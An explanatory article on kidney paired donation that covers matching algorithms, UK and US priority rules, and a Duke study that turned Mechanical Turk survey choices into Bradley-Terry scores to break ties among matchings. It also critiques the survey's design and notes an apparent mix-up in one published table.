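# Simulated effects of survey-derived priorities in kidney exchange

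## How a kidney exchange decides who is matched

Kidney exchange, or kidney paired donation, arranges transplants for patients who have a willing living donor but cannot use that donor's kidney. The patient and donor together are called a patient-donor pair. For example, a husband may want to give a kidney to his wife, but tests show that her body would reject it, so the couple joins a pool of other such pairs. If his kidney suits another patient in the pool, and that patient's donor suits his wife, each donor can give a kidney to the other's patient.

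The idea of kidney exchange dates from 1986. Surgeons in South Korea carried out the first exchanges in 1991, and the Netherlands set up the first national programme in 2004, according to *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange*, a literature survey by Barkel, Colley and colleagues (2025). Finding swaps in a large pool requires a computer. There are rarely enough suitable kidneys for everyone, so the algorithm that picks the swaps also determines who keeps waiting.

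Committees usually write the priorities used to decide who is matched. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, a group based largely at Duke University, based them on public opinion instead in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They asked members of the public which patients should come first, then simulated years of matching using the answers.

### Why a willing donor may be unable to give

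Barkel and colleagues cite a European figure that around 40% of living donors are medically incompatible with the person they want to help. One common obstacle is blood type. A and B are markers on a person's cells, and the immune system attacks a marker that the body does not carry. Type O donors have neither marker, so they can give to patients of any blood type. Type AB patients can accept a kidney from a donor of any blood type because they have both markers.

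| Patient's blood type | Donor types the patient can accept |
|---|---|
| O | O |
| A | A, O |
| B | B, O |
| AB | A, B, AB, O |

A type O donor can usually give directly to a partner of any blood type without an exchange, so few type O donors enter the pool. This makes it hard to match type O patients in the pool, such as those whose donor is type A, because they can accept only type O kidneys.

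The other obstacle is sensitization. A second set of markers, the human leucocyte antigens (HLA), varies far more from person to person than blood type does. A patient who has been exposed to foreign HLA through a transfusion, a pregnancy or an earlier transplant may have made antibodies against them. About a third of people who receive blood transfusions become sensitized, according to Kidney Care UK's *Kidney transplant patients will now get double matched blood to reduce sensitisation*. A highly sensitized patient has antibodies that rule out most donors, whatever their blood type. Exchanges first screen for this by computer. A laboratory then runs a crossmatch, which tests the patient's blood against the particular donor's and rules out some matches that passed the computer screen.

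### Cycles, chains and the compatibility graph

Researchers draw the pool as a compatibility graph, with one node for each pair and an arrow from pair X to pair Y wherever X's donor could give to Y's patient. Donors in a pair give only if their own patient receives a kidney, so exchanges among pairs alone must form closed loops, called cycles. In a cycle of two, each donor gives to the other pair's patient. In a cycle of three, X's donor gives to Y's patient, Y's donor to Z's patient, and Z's donor to X's patient.

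Exchanges limit cycles to two, three or at most four pairs, although a cycle could in theory include a hundred, because hospitals try to do all the operations in a cycle at the same time. If the operations took place on different days, a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney. The next patient would then lose the promised kidney, and their own donor might already have given one. Barkel and colleagues note that most countries' laws do not allow a promise to donate an organ to be made binding. Each transplant involves two operations, so a cycle of three pairs needs six at once.

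The UK's national transplant service, NHSBT, prefers simultaneous donor surgery, but its policy *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) allows gaps of up to 14 days for logistical reasons. A longer gap needs approval from the chair or deputy chair of the committee that wrote the policy.

Long cycles are also fragile, because one failed crossmatch or one sick patient can stop every transplant in the cycle. If each planned transplant had an independent 90% chance of passing the final checks (an invented figure), a cycle of three would go ahead 73% of the time and a cycle of ten only 35%. In practice, only about 69% of the transplants that the UK programme selected between 2019 and 2023 reached surgery, based on figures from Barkel and colleagues.

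Chains avoid part of this problem. A chain starts with a non-directed donor, someone who offers a kidney without having a patient of their own in the pool. That donor gives to the patient in one pair, whose donor gives to the patient in the next, and so on. Every patient receives a kidney before their own donor gives one, so if someone backs out, the chain stops but no pair has given a kidney without receiving one. The surgeries can be spread over time, and one early chain reached ten transplants over eight months. The last donor gives to someone on the waiting list for deceased donors' kidneys, or waits as a "bridge donor" to continue the chain in a later run.

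Long chains still break. Leishman, Formica and colleagues reported that the US national programme had cut the longest permitted segment of a chain from 20 matches to 4 for this reason, in *Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program (KPDPP)* (2013). Freedman and colleagues follow the usual method of giving each non-directed donor a dummy patient, who is compatible with every donor and needs no kidney. The dummy closes the chain into a loop, so chains need no special treatment in the mathematics.

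A matching is a set of cycles and chains that have no pair in common, since no donor gives more than one kidney. NHSBT (2020) reported on a run in February of that year with 299 pairs, 277 patients (some patients bring more than one donor) and 29 non-directed donors. The algorithm found 4 two-way cycles, 8 three-way cycles, 6 short chains and 17 long ones, for a total of 95 potential transplants. Each of the 23 chains ended with a kidney for the ordinary waiting list, which left 72 for patients in the scheme. About three in four of the 277 patients were therefore not matched, even before any crossmatch had failed.

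### The matching problem as an integer program

To choose a matching, Freedman and colleagues use a standard formulation. First list every permitted cycle and chain in the graph. For each item c on the list, create a variable x_c that equals 1 if the exchange selects c and 0 if it does not. Each arrow carries a weight, a number for how much that transplant counts, and w_c is the sum of the weights on the arrows in c. The problem is then:

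> maximize Σ w_c x_c, summed over every cycle and chain c on the list
>
> subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 for each pair v, summed over the cycles and chains that contain v
>
> with every x_c equal to 0 or 1

The middle line keeps each pair in at most one chosen cycle or chain. The problem is an integer program, an optimization problem whose variables must take whole-number values, because each cycle or chain is either chosen or not. If every arrow has weight 1, w_c is the number of transplants in c, and the solution is a maximum-size matching, which gives a kidney to as many patients as possible.

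If only two-way swaps are allowed, known algorithms can solve the problem quickly even as the pool grows. Once the limit on cycle length is three or any larger fixed number, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means that no known method is guaranteed to be quick on every large pool. The list of possible cycles can also get long. If every donor suited every patient, 299 pairs would have about 44,500 two-way cycles and 8.8 million three-way cycles. Real graphs are far sparser, and exchanges solve the problem with integer-programming software.

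Giving transplants different weights can change how many people get a kidney. If one patient's transplant counts 5 and two other patients' transplants count 2 each, a program that maximizes total weight will choose the one transplant over the other two when it can't arrange all three. An exchange that wants to favour some patients must therefore decide how large the weights should be and whether they may reduce the total number of transplants.

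### A tie among three pairs

Weights can matter even when the number of transplants is fixed. Freedman and colleagues show this with a pool of three pairs. Pair P has a type A patient and a type B donor. Pairs Q and R each have a type B patient and a type A donor. No patient has antibodies that would prevent a transplant from a donor with a compatible blood type.

P's donor is compatible with the patients in Q and R, and the donors in Q and R are both compatible with P's patient. Q and R cannot exchange kidneys with each other, since a type B patient cannot accept a type A kidney. That leaves two possible cycles, P with Q and P with R, and P can be in only one of them. With all weights at 1, the program is to maximize 2x_PQ + 2x_PR subject to x_PQ + x_PR ≤ 1. Either cycle gives the maximum of two transplants. P's patient gets a kidney in both cases, but only one of the two type B patients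 does, and nothing in the program favors either one.

The solver returns one of the two optimal solutions, and which one depends on details of the software. Barkel and colleagues describe work by Demeulemeester and others showing that general-purpose solvers do not return all the optimal solutions with equal probability. Leaving the tie to the software can therefore favour some patients over others, even though nobody decided that it should.

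Alternatively, the exchange could choose based on a fact about the two patients. It could prefer whoever has waited longer or whoever will be harder to match next time. It could also prefer the younger patient, though age is a different and more contentious kind of reason.

### Priorities in working exchanges

Many kidney exchange programmes optimize a list of objectives in a fixed order, a method called hierarchical optimization. The software finds the best achievable value of the first objective, holds it there, optimizes the second, and so on. Spain's national programme, as Barkel and colleagues describe it, first maximizes the number of transplants. Among the matchings that achieve this number, it looks for the one with the most separate cycles and chains, which keeps each one short. Next it maximizes the number of possible backup transplants that would allow a repair if someone dropped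 out. Last, it considers the weights on individual transplants.

The UK programme runs its matching four times a year and, as NHSBT's *UK Living Kidney Sharing Scheme* explains, allows only cycles and chains of two or three transplants. The policy in force since April 2026 sets five criteria, in this order:

1. the most "effective" two-transplant exchanges, counting any three-transplant exchange with a two-transplant one inside it that could go ahead alone;
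2. the most transplants in total;
3. the fewest three-transplant exchanges;
4. the most two-transplant exchanges embedded in the three-transplant ones;
5. the highest total match score.

British planners prioritize the number of two-way exchanges over the total number of planned transplants. Two-way exchanges are less likely to collapse, which matters because nearly a third of selected transplants fall through.

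Facts about individual patients enter mainly through the fifth criterion, which scores each potential transplant. It gives 50 points for each earlier matching run the patient took part in, up to 50 for how sensitized the patient is, up to 15 for a close HLA match, and 3 if the two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart. One earlier run counts as much as the most extreme sensitization, and after a few runs the points for waiting outweigh all the others combined. No points depend on the patient's own age or how the patient has lived. Under a separate rule, however, NHSBT does not offer a non-directed donor's kidney to anyone 30 or more years older than the donor.

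In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has run a national pilot programme since 2010, alongside several private exchanges. The programme expresses its priorities as points. Under the rule in OPTN (2019), every match gets 100 base points, plus more from a table. UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated*, a notice from the contractor that ran the system, lists additions for the patient's sensitization, for the blood types of the patient and the paired donor, for an earlier clear crossmatch with the same donor, and for "orphaned" patients, whose own donor gave a kidney while they received none. According to *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program's New Priority Points Policy*, the sensitization points follow a sliding scale, and the policy's aims included fairer access for hard-to-match patients. The policy took effect on 24 October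 2019 and seems to have stayed in place, since HRSA's *Policies*, the federal list of amendments to the network's rules, shows no change to these points between early 2021 and November 2025.

A system of points can behave differently from an ordered list. If each match is worth 100 points and the software maximizes the total, a single match with more than 100 extra points would beat two matches with none. Points also don't always reflect a judgment about patients. An earlier version of the US rules gave 75 points when the donor and the patient were at the same hospital. In *Tuning the OPTN's KPD Optimization Algorithm*, Stewart, Leishman and colleagues (2013) looked at raising that figure so that hospitals would enter their easy-to-match pairs instead of keeping them back.

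Expert committees set the rules in both countries: the Kidney Advisory Group in Britain, and in America the network's kidney transplantation committee, with its board's approval. Freedman and colleagues criticize the resulting weights as often opaque and ad hoc. "Opaque" is a harsh word for the British policy, which publishes its exact scores, though publishing them does not explain why one earlier run should be worth 50 points rather than 20.

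The Duke group proposed taking the weights from the public instead. They asked lay people to choose repeatedly between two imaginary patients, turned the choices into a score for each type of patient, and used the scores only to choose among matchings that already had the maximum number of transplants. The scores can therefore change who receives a kidney in a given round of matching without reducing the number of patients matched in that round.

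## From survey answers to patient scores

Freedman and colleagues ran two surveys between autumn 2016 and summer 2017. They recruited respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. One survey asked which facts about a patient should affect who gets a kidney. The other asked a new group to choose between imaginary patients who differed in those facts.

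The work exists in three versions. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values* (Freedman, 2017), a graduation thesis at Duke, includes both questionnaires and the raw counts of answers. A conference paper followed in 2018 and a longer journal article in 2020. All three use the same survey data, but some useful details appear in only one.

### Which attributes should count

One hundred people took the survey on attributes and were paid $0.85 each. They read that a country was creating a policy for a waiting list of people who need a kidney from a stranger. They then listed at least four factors that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and at least four that it ought not to, and gave reasons. Respondents answered in their own words so that the researchers' ideas would have less influence on the list.

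Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories. They kept eight categories after discarding nonsensical answers, factors that the matching algorithm already used (such as medical compatibility), and categories that respondents more often said should be ignored than considered. Race presumably fell into this last group, since Freedman and colleagues report that most respondents did not find it acceptable.

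| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health, behavioural (diet, drinking, drug use) | 53 | 5 |
| Health, general (other illnesses) | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future (length and quality of life) | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude (mental readiness for surgery) | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three categories and dropped the rest because the count falls sharply from 44 for general health to 18 for dependents. The cut also kept the next survey short, though they do not give this as a reason. Three attributes with two values each make 8 types of patient and 28 possible pairs. A fourth would have made 16 types and 120 pairs, which is a lot for a participant to compare for one dollar.

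The form used age as its sample answer. Respondents read on the form that some people may think the policy should consider age, and that such a person would write "age" in one of the boxes. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that this probably made respondents more likely to list age. They had chosen it because it came up often in informal trials and because existing kidney policy already uses it to some extent. The 2018 paper does not mention the example.

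The next page of the form asked for factors to ignore and used the same example, but only 10 answers there named age. That suggests a real preference for counting age. However, anyone who had just listed age as relevant had little reason to list it as irrelevant, so the 80 to 10 split probably overstates the agreement.

Open questions also measure what comes to mind, which is different from what people would accept. The researchers give the example of criminal record, which only 9 answers said should count. They suggest that perhaps 30 people would have said yes to a direct question, but few thought of crime while answering a survey about health policy. Freedman's thesis overstates this result by reporting that 69% of respondents wanted criminal record included. The 69% is 9 out of 13 mentions, and most of the hundred respondents never brought it up.

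*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler and colleagues, 2024) included dependents and criminal record again in a later kidney survey, which repeated its questions over two weeks to see whether people's answers changed. One of its studies described patients by their dependents, past crimes, daily drinks and the decades of life a transplant would add, with three levels of each, according to *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025). The ranking of patients in the Duke experiments therefore depends partly on which attributes the researchers kept after the first survey.

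### Eight imaginary patients

For the second survey, the researchers gave each of the three attributes two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problems or skin cancer in remission. The eight combinations are the patient profiles.

Some of these choices were meant to avoid confusion. The younger patient was 30 rather than 20 because a 20-year-old who drank heavily would also be breaking the law. The drinking took place before diagnosis because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list. Skin cancer was chosen because it is well known and unrelated to kidney disease.

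The researchers paid 289 new respondents $1.00 each and asked them to imagine that a kidney had just become available and choose which of two patients would receive it. Both patients had joined the list at the same time, came from the same neighbourhood and were compatible with the kidney. Each respondent judged all 28 pairs in random order and had to choose one patient each time, which produced 289 × 28 = 8,092 choices.

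| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health | Share of comparisons in which respondents chose this profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | healthy | 94.0% |
| 3 | 30 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% |
| 2 | 30 | frequent | healthy | 63.2% |
| 5 | 70 | rare | healthy | 56.1% |
| 4 | 30 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 43.5% |
| 7 | 70 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 36.3% |
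| 6 | 70 | frequent | healthy | 23.7% |
| 8 | 70 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 6.4% |

Respondents favoured the young, the light drinkers and the healthy, as the researchers had expected. They also counted heavy drinking against a patient more than cancer in remission. They chose profile 3, who has had cancer but rarely drinks, over profile 2, who is healthy but drinks heavily, by 201 to 88. They chose profile 7 over profile 6, two older patients with the same difference, by almost the same margin, 199 to 90.

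These comparisons depend on the values the researchers picked. A gap of 40 years is large, and so is the gap between one drink a month and five a day. If the patients had been 30 and 40, age would probably have mattered less, and drinking might have been the most important attribute. Freedman and colleagues similarly warn that the health result may not hold for another habit, such as drinking soda, or for skin cancer that is not in remission. Respondents also had no expert advice on how dangerous skin cancer in remission is, so some may have overestimated the risk.

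Respondents took seven minutes on average, including a question about strategy and a demographic questionnaire, so they spent an average of at most 15 seconds on each choice. The fastest respondent finished in a minute and a half, or about three seconds per choice. Fourteen people gave the kidney to profile 8 over profile 1, although profile 8 is older, drank more and has had cancer. Some may have had a principle in mind, but others may have clicked without reading.

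### A waiting list and a single kidney

Both questionnaires described a waiting list for people who have no compatible friend or relative willing to donate, and neither mentioned kidney exchange. A respondent who knew about exchanges could reasonably think that a 70-year-old whose wife is giving a kidney to a stranger has the same claim as anyone else in the pool. Respondents had no chance to take such a donation into account.

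The survey question fits the simplest ties. In the pool of three pairs described earlier, the exchange can help the patient in pair Q or the patient in pair R, and nothing else changes. In a larger pool, two matchings of equal size may differ by several patients on each side. The survey collected no answers about groups, so the researchers have to assume that adding up individual scores gives a sensible result.

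The respondents were also unrepresentative of the public. The 2020 article calls them "very diverse" because their ages ranged from 19 to 70 in the second survey, their political views from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and their education from some high school to a doctorate. These ranges show only that at least one person was at each end. Freedman's thesis reports that almost half of the participants were between 26 and 35, and almost three-quarters were white. Recruiting through an online work platform also favours people with certain technical skills and kinds of employment.

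Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and do not advocate using its weights in a real exchange. They say that real use would need more than two values for attributes such as age, and input from patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff. They are less sure how much influence each group should have. They point out that medical training does not obviously help anyone judge how much having small children should count in a patient's favor.

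### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking things from pairwise contests, such as sports teams from their match results. Each profile i gets a positive score p_i, and the model gives the probability that a respondent will choose profile i over profile j as:

> P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

Two patients with equal scores each have a 50% chance. If one patient's score is three times the other's, the patient with the higher score has a 75% chance. Only the ratio between scores matters, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The researchers therefore set the top score to 1.

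The 2020 article explains the method with three patients, a, b and c. Suppose 100 people judge each pair, and 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. Fixing a's score at 1 leaves only two scores to fit three results. To match the first result exactly, b's score must be 37/63, or about 0.59. To match the second, c's must be 28/72, or about 0.39. Those scores give b about a 60% chance of being chosen over c, but 58% of people chose b.

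The software finds the scores that make the full set of answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. Here they are 1.00 for a, 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. These scores predict a 64% chance of choosing a over b, 71% for a over c and 59% for b over c, each about one percentage point from the real result. The errors cancel out for each patient. For example, respondents chose a 135 times (63 + 72), and the fitted scores also predict about 135.

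Freedman and colleagues fitted the model to all 8,092 choices. They used BradleyTerry2, a package for the statistics program R, and estimated a separate score for each profile. They call these the direct scores. The raw counts in Freedman's thesis make it possible to compare the model's predictions with what respondents did, for example when profile 1 was one of the two patients:

| Profile | Direct score | Predicted share choosing profile 1 over it | Actual share |
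|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.236 | 81% | 89% |
| 2 | 0.103 | 91% | 96% |
| 5 | 0.070 | 93% | 92% |
| 4 | 0.036 | 97% | 95% |
| 7 | 0.024 | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 0.011 | 99% | 97% |
| 8 | 0.003 | 99.7% | 95% |

The fit is decent but not exact. The predicted share of people choosing profile 1 climbs steadily towards 100% as the other patient's score falls, while the actual share stays between 89% and 97%. The model predicts that about 1 of the 289 people will choose profile 8 over profile 1, but 14 did. The model cannot represent a small group who click at random or follow the opposite principle whichever patients they see.

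The patients' position on the screen made little difference to the scores. Half of the respondents saw each pair in reverse order, and Freedman's thesis gives separate scores for the two halves. No score differs by more than 0.016 between the halves, and the profiles rank in the same order in both.

### What a score measures

The ratio of two profiles' scores gives the odds that a respondent will choose one over the other. Profile 1's score is about 4.2 times profile 3's, so under the model the odds of choosing profile 1 over profile 3 are about 4.2 to 1. This does not mean that respondents thought saving profile 1 was 4.2 times as important, and Freedman and colleagues explicitly warn against that reading.

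The odds depend on how many people prefer a patient, regardless of how strongly they prefer them. If all 289 respondents thought profile 1 deserved the kidney only slightly more than profile 3, they would all choose profile 1, and the estimated ratio between the two profiles' scores could grow without limit. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the documentation for the BradleyTerry2 package, notes that estimates can become infinite when the results separate completely in this way. If instead 60% felt strongly that profile 1 should come first and the other 40% mildly disagreed, the ratio would be only 1.5.

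The scores of profiles 2 to 8 add up to about 0.48, less than the score of profile 1 alone. A program that treated the scores as amounts of value and maximized their total would therefore give one kidney to a patient with profile 1 rather than seven kidneys to seven patients, one with each of the other profiles. Nobody in the survey endorsed such a trade-off, because every question concerned a single kidney, so the researchers used the scores only to break ties. Freedman's thesis suggests that a future survey could ask people to compare groups of different sizes. An exchange could then let the resulting weights reduce the number of transplants, if that was what people wanted.

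Even in a choice between two patients, most respondents may not have preferred the one with the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the data cover all pairs evenly, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their average success against all the others, as the Borda count voting rule does. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) had proved a similar result for data that pool people with different values. Both works are mainly about training chatbots on human ratings, but the mathematics also applies to kidney patients. Each pair in the Duke survey had exactly 289 judgments, so the scores must rank patients in the same order as their choice rates.

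In one of the 28 pairs, this ranking differs from the majority's choice. Profile 5 is a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks, and profile 4 is a 30-year-old who drank heavily and has had cancer. Respondents chose profile 4 by 151 to 138, but profile 5 has about twice the score. The model predicts that 66% of people would choose profile 5, while 48% did.

Profile 5's higher score comes from comparisons with other patients. When two patients were the same age, nearly everyone chose the one with the better health or habits. Profile 5 has the best health and habits of the four older patients, and respondents chose it in 807 of 867 comparisons with the other three. Profile 4 has the worst health and habits of the four younger patients, and respondents chose it in only 57 of 867 comparisons within that group. We can learn a lot from these results about how people rank patients of the same age,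 but little about whether a sober 70-year-old should come before a heavy-drinking 30-year-old.

A margin of 13 votes among 289 people could easily be chance, so the survey doesn't settle the order of profiles 4 and 5. But a matching rule based on the scores will choose profile 5 every time a tie comes down to these two patients. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, later criticized using a single set of scores because it ignores how much respondents disagreed.

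### Scores built from attributes

Both published papers also give a second set of scores, which they call attribute-based. For these, the model estimates the effect of each attribute and calculates every profile's score from those effects, instead of estimating eight separate scores. The thesis does not include these scores, but it lists estimating the effects of individual characteristics as a possible improvement.

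The papers describe the score as a linear function of the attributes. In the documentation for BradleyTerry2, however, the linear function gives the logarithm of the score:

> log p_i = Σ β_r x_ir + U_i

Here x_ir is 1 if profile i has the less favoured value of attribute r and 0 if not, β_r is the effect of that attribute, and U_i is an error term. Because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, each unfavourable attribute should multiply a patient's score by a fixed factor, leaving the error terms aside. Profile 2 differs from profile 1 only in drinking, so its score is the drinking factor. Profile 3's score is the cancer factor, and profile 5's is the age factor. Profile 4 has heavy drinking and cancer, so its score should be profile 2's times profile 3's.

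The printed scores do not fit this pattern. The papers give 0.291 for profile 2 and 0.132 for profile 3, which multiply to 0.038, but the printed score for profile 4 is 0.089. Profile 8, with all three unfavourable attributes, should have 0.038 × 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.0015, but the papers give 0.0034. The printed scores also reverse three neighbouring pairs in the ranking, putting profile 2 above 3, profile 4 above 5, and profile 6 above 7.

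The rows in the table follow the order of popularity: 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 8. If the attribute-based numbers are instead read in the order of the profile numbers, from 1 to 8, everything fits:

| Profile | Printed score | Score after reordering | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | starting point |
| 3 | 0.132 | 0.291 | cancer factor |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.132 | drinking factor |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.089 | age factor |
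| 4 | 0.089 | 0.038 | 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.038 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.026 | 0.089 × 0.291 = 0.026 |
| 6 | 0.026 | 0.012 | 0.089 × 0.132 = 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.089 × 0.132 × 0.291 = 0.003 |

With the full printed figures, the four products match to all eight decimal places. The reordered scores also rank the profiles in the same order as the direct scores. Somebody probably pasted a column sorted by profile number next to rows sorted by popularity. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither published version mentions a mistake. The error terms could explain some departure from exact multiplication in the printed order, but they would hardly produce a perfect match in another order. The same column appears in the 2018 paper by Freedman and colleagues and in the 2020 article, so the mix-up probably happened before the first publication.

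In the corrected order, the factors roughly measure the strength of each preference. All else equal, the estimated odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old, 7.6 to 1 for the light drinker over the heavy drinker, and 3.4 to 1 for the patient without cancer over the one in remission. Readers of the printed column would wrongly conclude that respondents minded cancer more than heavy drinking, but respondents chose the light drinker with cancer by 201 to 88. The mix-up does not affect the simulated matches, because the researchers used the direct scores for those.

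## The tie-breaking rule and the simulated pool

Freedman and colleagues use the direct scores as weights on the arrows in the matching program. An arrow's weight depends only on the patient it points to, so every arrow to a patient with profile 3 has a weight of 0.236, whoever the donor is. They solve the program twice in each round to keep the scores from reducing the number of matches.

### Solving the program twice

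The first solve takes no account of profiles. Every arrow has weight 1, so the result is a maximum-size matching, and the algorithm records the number of patients in it as Q. The second solve uses the scores and adds a constraint:

> maximize Σ s_c x_c, summed over every permitted cycle and chain c
>
> subject to Σ x_c ≤ 1 for each pair v, summed over the cycles and chains that contain v
>
> and Σ |c| x_c ≥ Q, summed over every permitted cycle and chain c
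>
> with every x_c equal to 0 or 1

Here s_c is the sum of the scores of the patients in c, and |c| is the number of pairs in c. The third line is the new constraint. No matching can include more than Q pairs, so "at least Q" means "exactly Q", and Freedman's thesis uses an equals sign in this line. The second solve therefore considers only maximum-size matchings and returns the one with the highest total score.

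Adding a large enough number to every score could give the same result with a single solve. In a pool of 300 pairs, adding 300 would be enough. Each extra transplant would then add at least 300 to the total, and choosing different patients could not make up for losing one, because no original score is above 1. Solving twice avoids such large weights but requires solving a hard optimization problem twice a day.

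Freedman's thesis includes an example with six pairs. Pairs 5 and 6 can swap with each other. Pairs 1 and 2 can form a cycle of three with either pair 3 or pair 4. The first solve gives Q = 5, two patients from the swap and three from the cycle, so either pair 3 or pair 4 has to wait.

Suppose the patient in pair 3 is a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily (profile 2, score 0.103), and the patient in pair 4 is a 30-year-old light drinker with cancer in remission (profile 3, score 0.236). The other four patients receive a kidney either way and add the same amount to both totals. The second solve picks the matching with pair 4, because its total is 0.133 higher.

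In that example the constraint changes nothing, because both options have five patients. Freedman and colleagues also describe a pool of four pairs in which it matters. The profiles in this table are invented to show how:

| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type | Patient's profile | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | AB | O | 5 | 0.070 |
| X | O | AB | 1 | 1.000 |
| Y | O | A | 2 | 0.103 |
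| Z | A | AB | 3 | 0.236 |

Pair W has compatible blood types, so its patient must have antibodies against the donor. The patients in pairs X and Y are both type O, and only W's donor can give to them. If W's donor gives to Y's patient, Y's donor can give to Z's patient and Z's donor to W's, which makes three transplants. If W's donor gives to X's patient, X's donor gives to W's patient and the cycle ends after two transplants.

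The swap between W and X has a higher total score than the cycle of three, 1.07 compared with about 0.41. But the first solve sets Q at 3, so the second solve can't choose the swap. X's patient, who has the best profile in the pool, therefore doesn't get a kidney.

### The reason for the constraint

Every survey question concerned a single kidney, so respondents never had to choose between, say, two patients with profile 1 and three with profile 2. Freedman and colleagues therefore thought it inappropriate to use the scores to make such choices.

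In her thesis, Freedman is more open to matching fewer pairs in order to follow priorities. She claims, without citing evidence, that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. She also argues for choosing matchings that fit society's values even when a larger matching exists, although the algorithm in the thesis cannot do this. In her follow-up paper, she instead calls matching as many pairs as possible "obviously morally preferable", all else equal.

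These are different reasons for the same rule. A better survey could justify relaxing the constraint if the problem is missing data, but no survey result would justify it if saving more people comes first as a matter of principle.

The constraint is also a value judgment, because it means one patient with profile 1 never outweighs two patients with profile 8. Most people would probably accept this as a default, but the researchers chose it, and survey respondents never answered a question about it either.

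The researchers' argument about missing data also applies to some ties between groups of equal size. Suppose one matching includes a patient with profile 1 and three patients with profile 8, while another has four patients with profile 3 in their place. The first group's scores add up to 1.008 and the second group's to 0.945, so the rule picks the first group, even though three of its four patients have the least popular profile in the survey.

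### Planned matches and completed transplants

Because of the constraint, the scores cannot reduce the number of patients the algorithm matches in any single round, and no simulation is needed to show this. However, the constraint does not guarantee the same number of completed transplants, for two reasons.

Some matchings are more fragile than others. Two maximum-size matchings could each include six patients, one through three swaps and the other through two cycles of three. If each planned transplant has an independent 50% chance of passing the final checks, and one failure stops the whole swap or cycle, a swap goes ahead 25% of the time and a cycle of three 12.5% of the time. On average, the three swaps produce 1.5 transplants and the two cycles of three produce 0.75.

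The score-based rule ignores cycle length, so it would choose longer cycles if their patients had higher scores. The equal-weight baseline also ignores cycle length, so neither rule has a built-in advantage in this respect. British planners avoid the problem by ranking two-way exchanges ahead of the total number of transplants.

The other reason is that today's choice affects tomorrow's pool. In the earlier pool of three pairs, P can swap with either Q or R. On Monday the rule picks Q because Q's patient has the higher score. On Tuesday a new pair arrives that could have swapped with Q but not with R, because R's patient has antibodies against the new donor. The exchange completes one swap over the two days, but it could have completed two if it had chosen R on Monday.

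Freedman and colleagues note that matching the maximum number of patients in each round does not guarantee equal totals over several years, because which patients are matched in one round affects how many the exchange can match later. Measuring that effect requires simulating many rounds.

### A simulated day

Freedman's thesis presents the algorithm but reports no simulations. Simulations first appear in the 2018 conference paper, for which Freedman and colleagues built a simulator from tools developed for *FutureMatch*, a 2015 paper by John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm. Dickerson also co-authored the 2018 paper.

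A simulated day goes like this:

1. Some new pairs join the pool and some waiting pairs leave.
2. The algorithm chooses a matching from the pairs in the pool.
3. Pairs without a match stay for the next day.
4. The simulator carries out the previous day's matches with a fixed chance of success and removes the matched pairs.

Freedman and colleagues give the chance of success as 0.5 in the 2020 article, while the 2018 paper mentions only "a certain success probability". The failures represent late medical incompatibilities, surgeons who reject a donor's kidney and logistical problems. The 50% success rate is lower than the recent British rate of about 69%. The simulator applies the same rate to everyone, although a patient with many antibodies is more likely to fail a crossmatch.

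Each run lasts five simulated years, or about 1,825 daily rounds. The researchers did 20 runs for each algorithm, or about 36,500 rounds. Freedman's follow-up has 50 runs of the same length. Repeating the runs shows how much the results vary with chance events, such as which pairs arrive, but not whether the simulated pool resembles a real one.

The pairs entering the pool differed slightly from one algorithm's simulations to another's. When Freedman and colleagues compare two sets of weights, they attribute the small remaining differences in results to this variation. Using the same sequence of pairs for each algorithm would have removed this noise and shown how each patient fared under both rules.

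The simulated exchange optimizes only over the pairs currently in the pool, like the exchanges that Dickerson and Sandholm criticize in *FutureMatch*. Neither solve accounts for future arrivals or holds back an easy-to-match pair to help a hard-to-match one later. Looking ahead could help with choices like Monday's tie in the example above.

### What the papers leave out

The papers describe the simulator in about two paragraphs, which omit many of its settings:

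| Setting | What the researchers report |
|---|---|
| Length of a run | 5 years, with matching every day |
| Number of runs | 20 per algorithm; 50 in the follow-up |
| Chance that a match succeeds | 0.5, in the 2020 article only |
| Source of the demographics | the UNOS exchange pool where possible, otherwise the US population |
| Arrivals and departures | "some" pairs each day |
| Size of the pool | no figure |
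| Longest cycle and chain | the symbols L and K, without values |
| Non-directed donors | part of the mathematical model; no number for the simulation |
| Share of patients with each profile | no figures |
| Sensitization | no figures |

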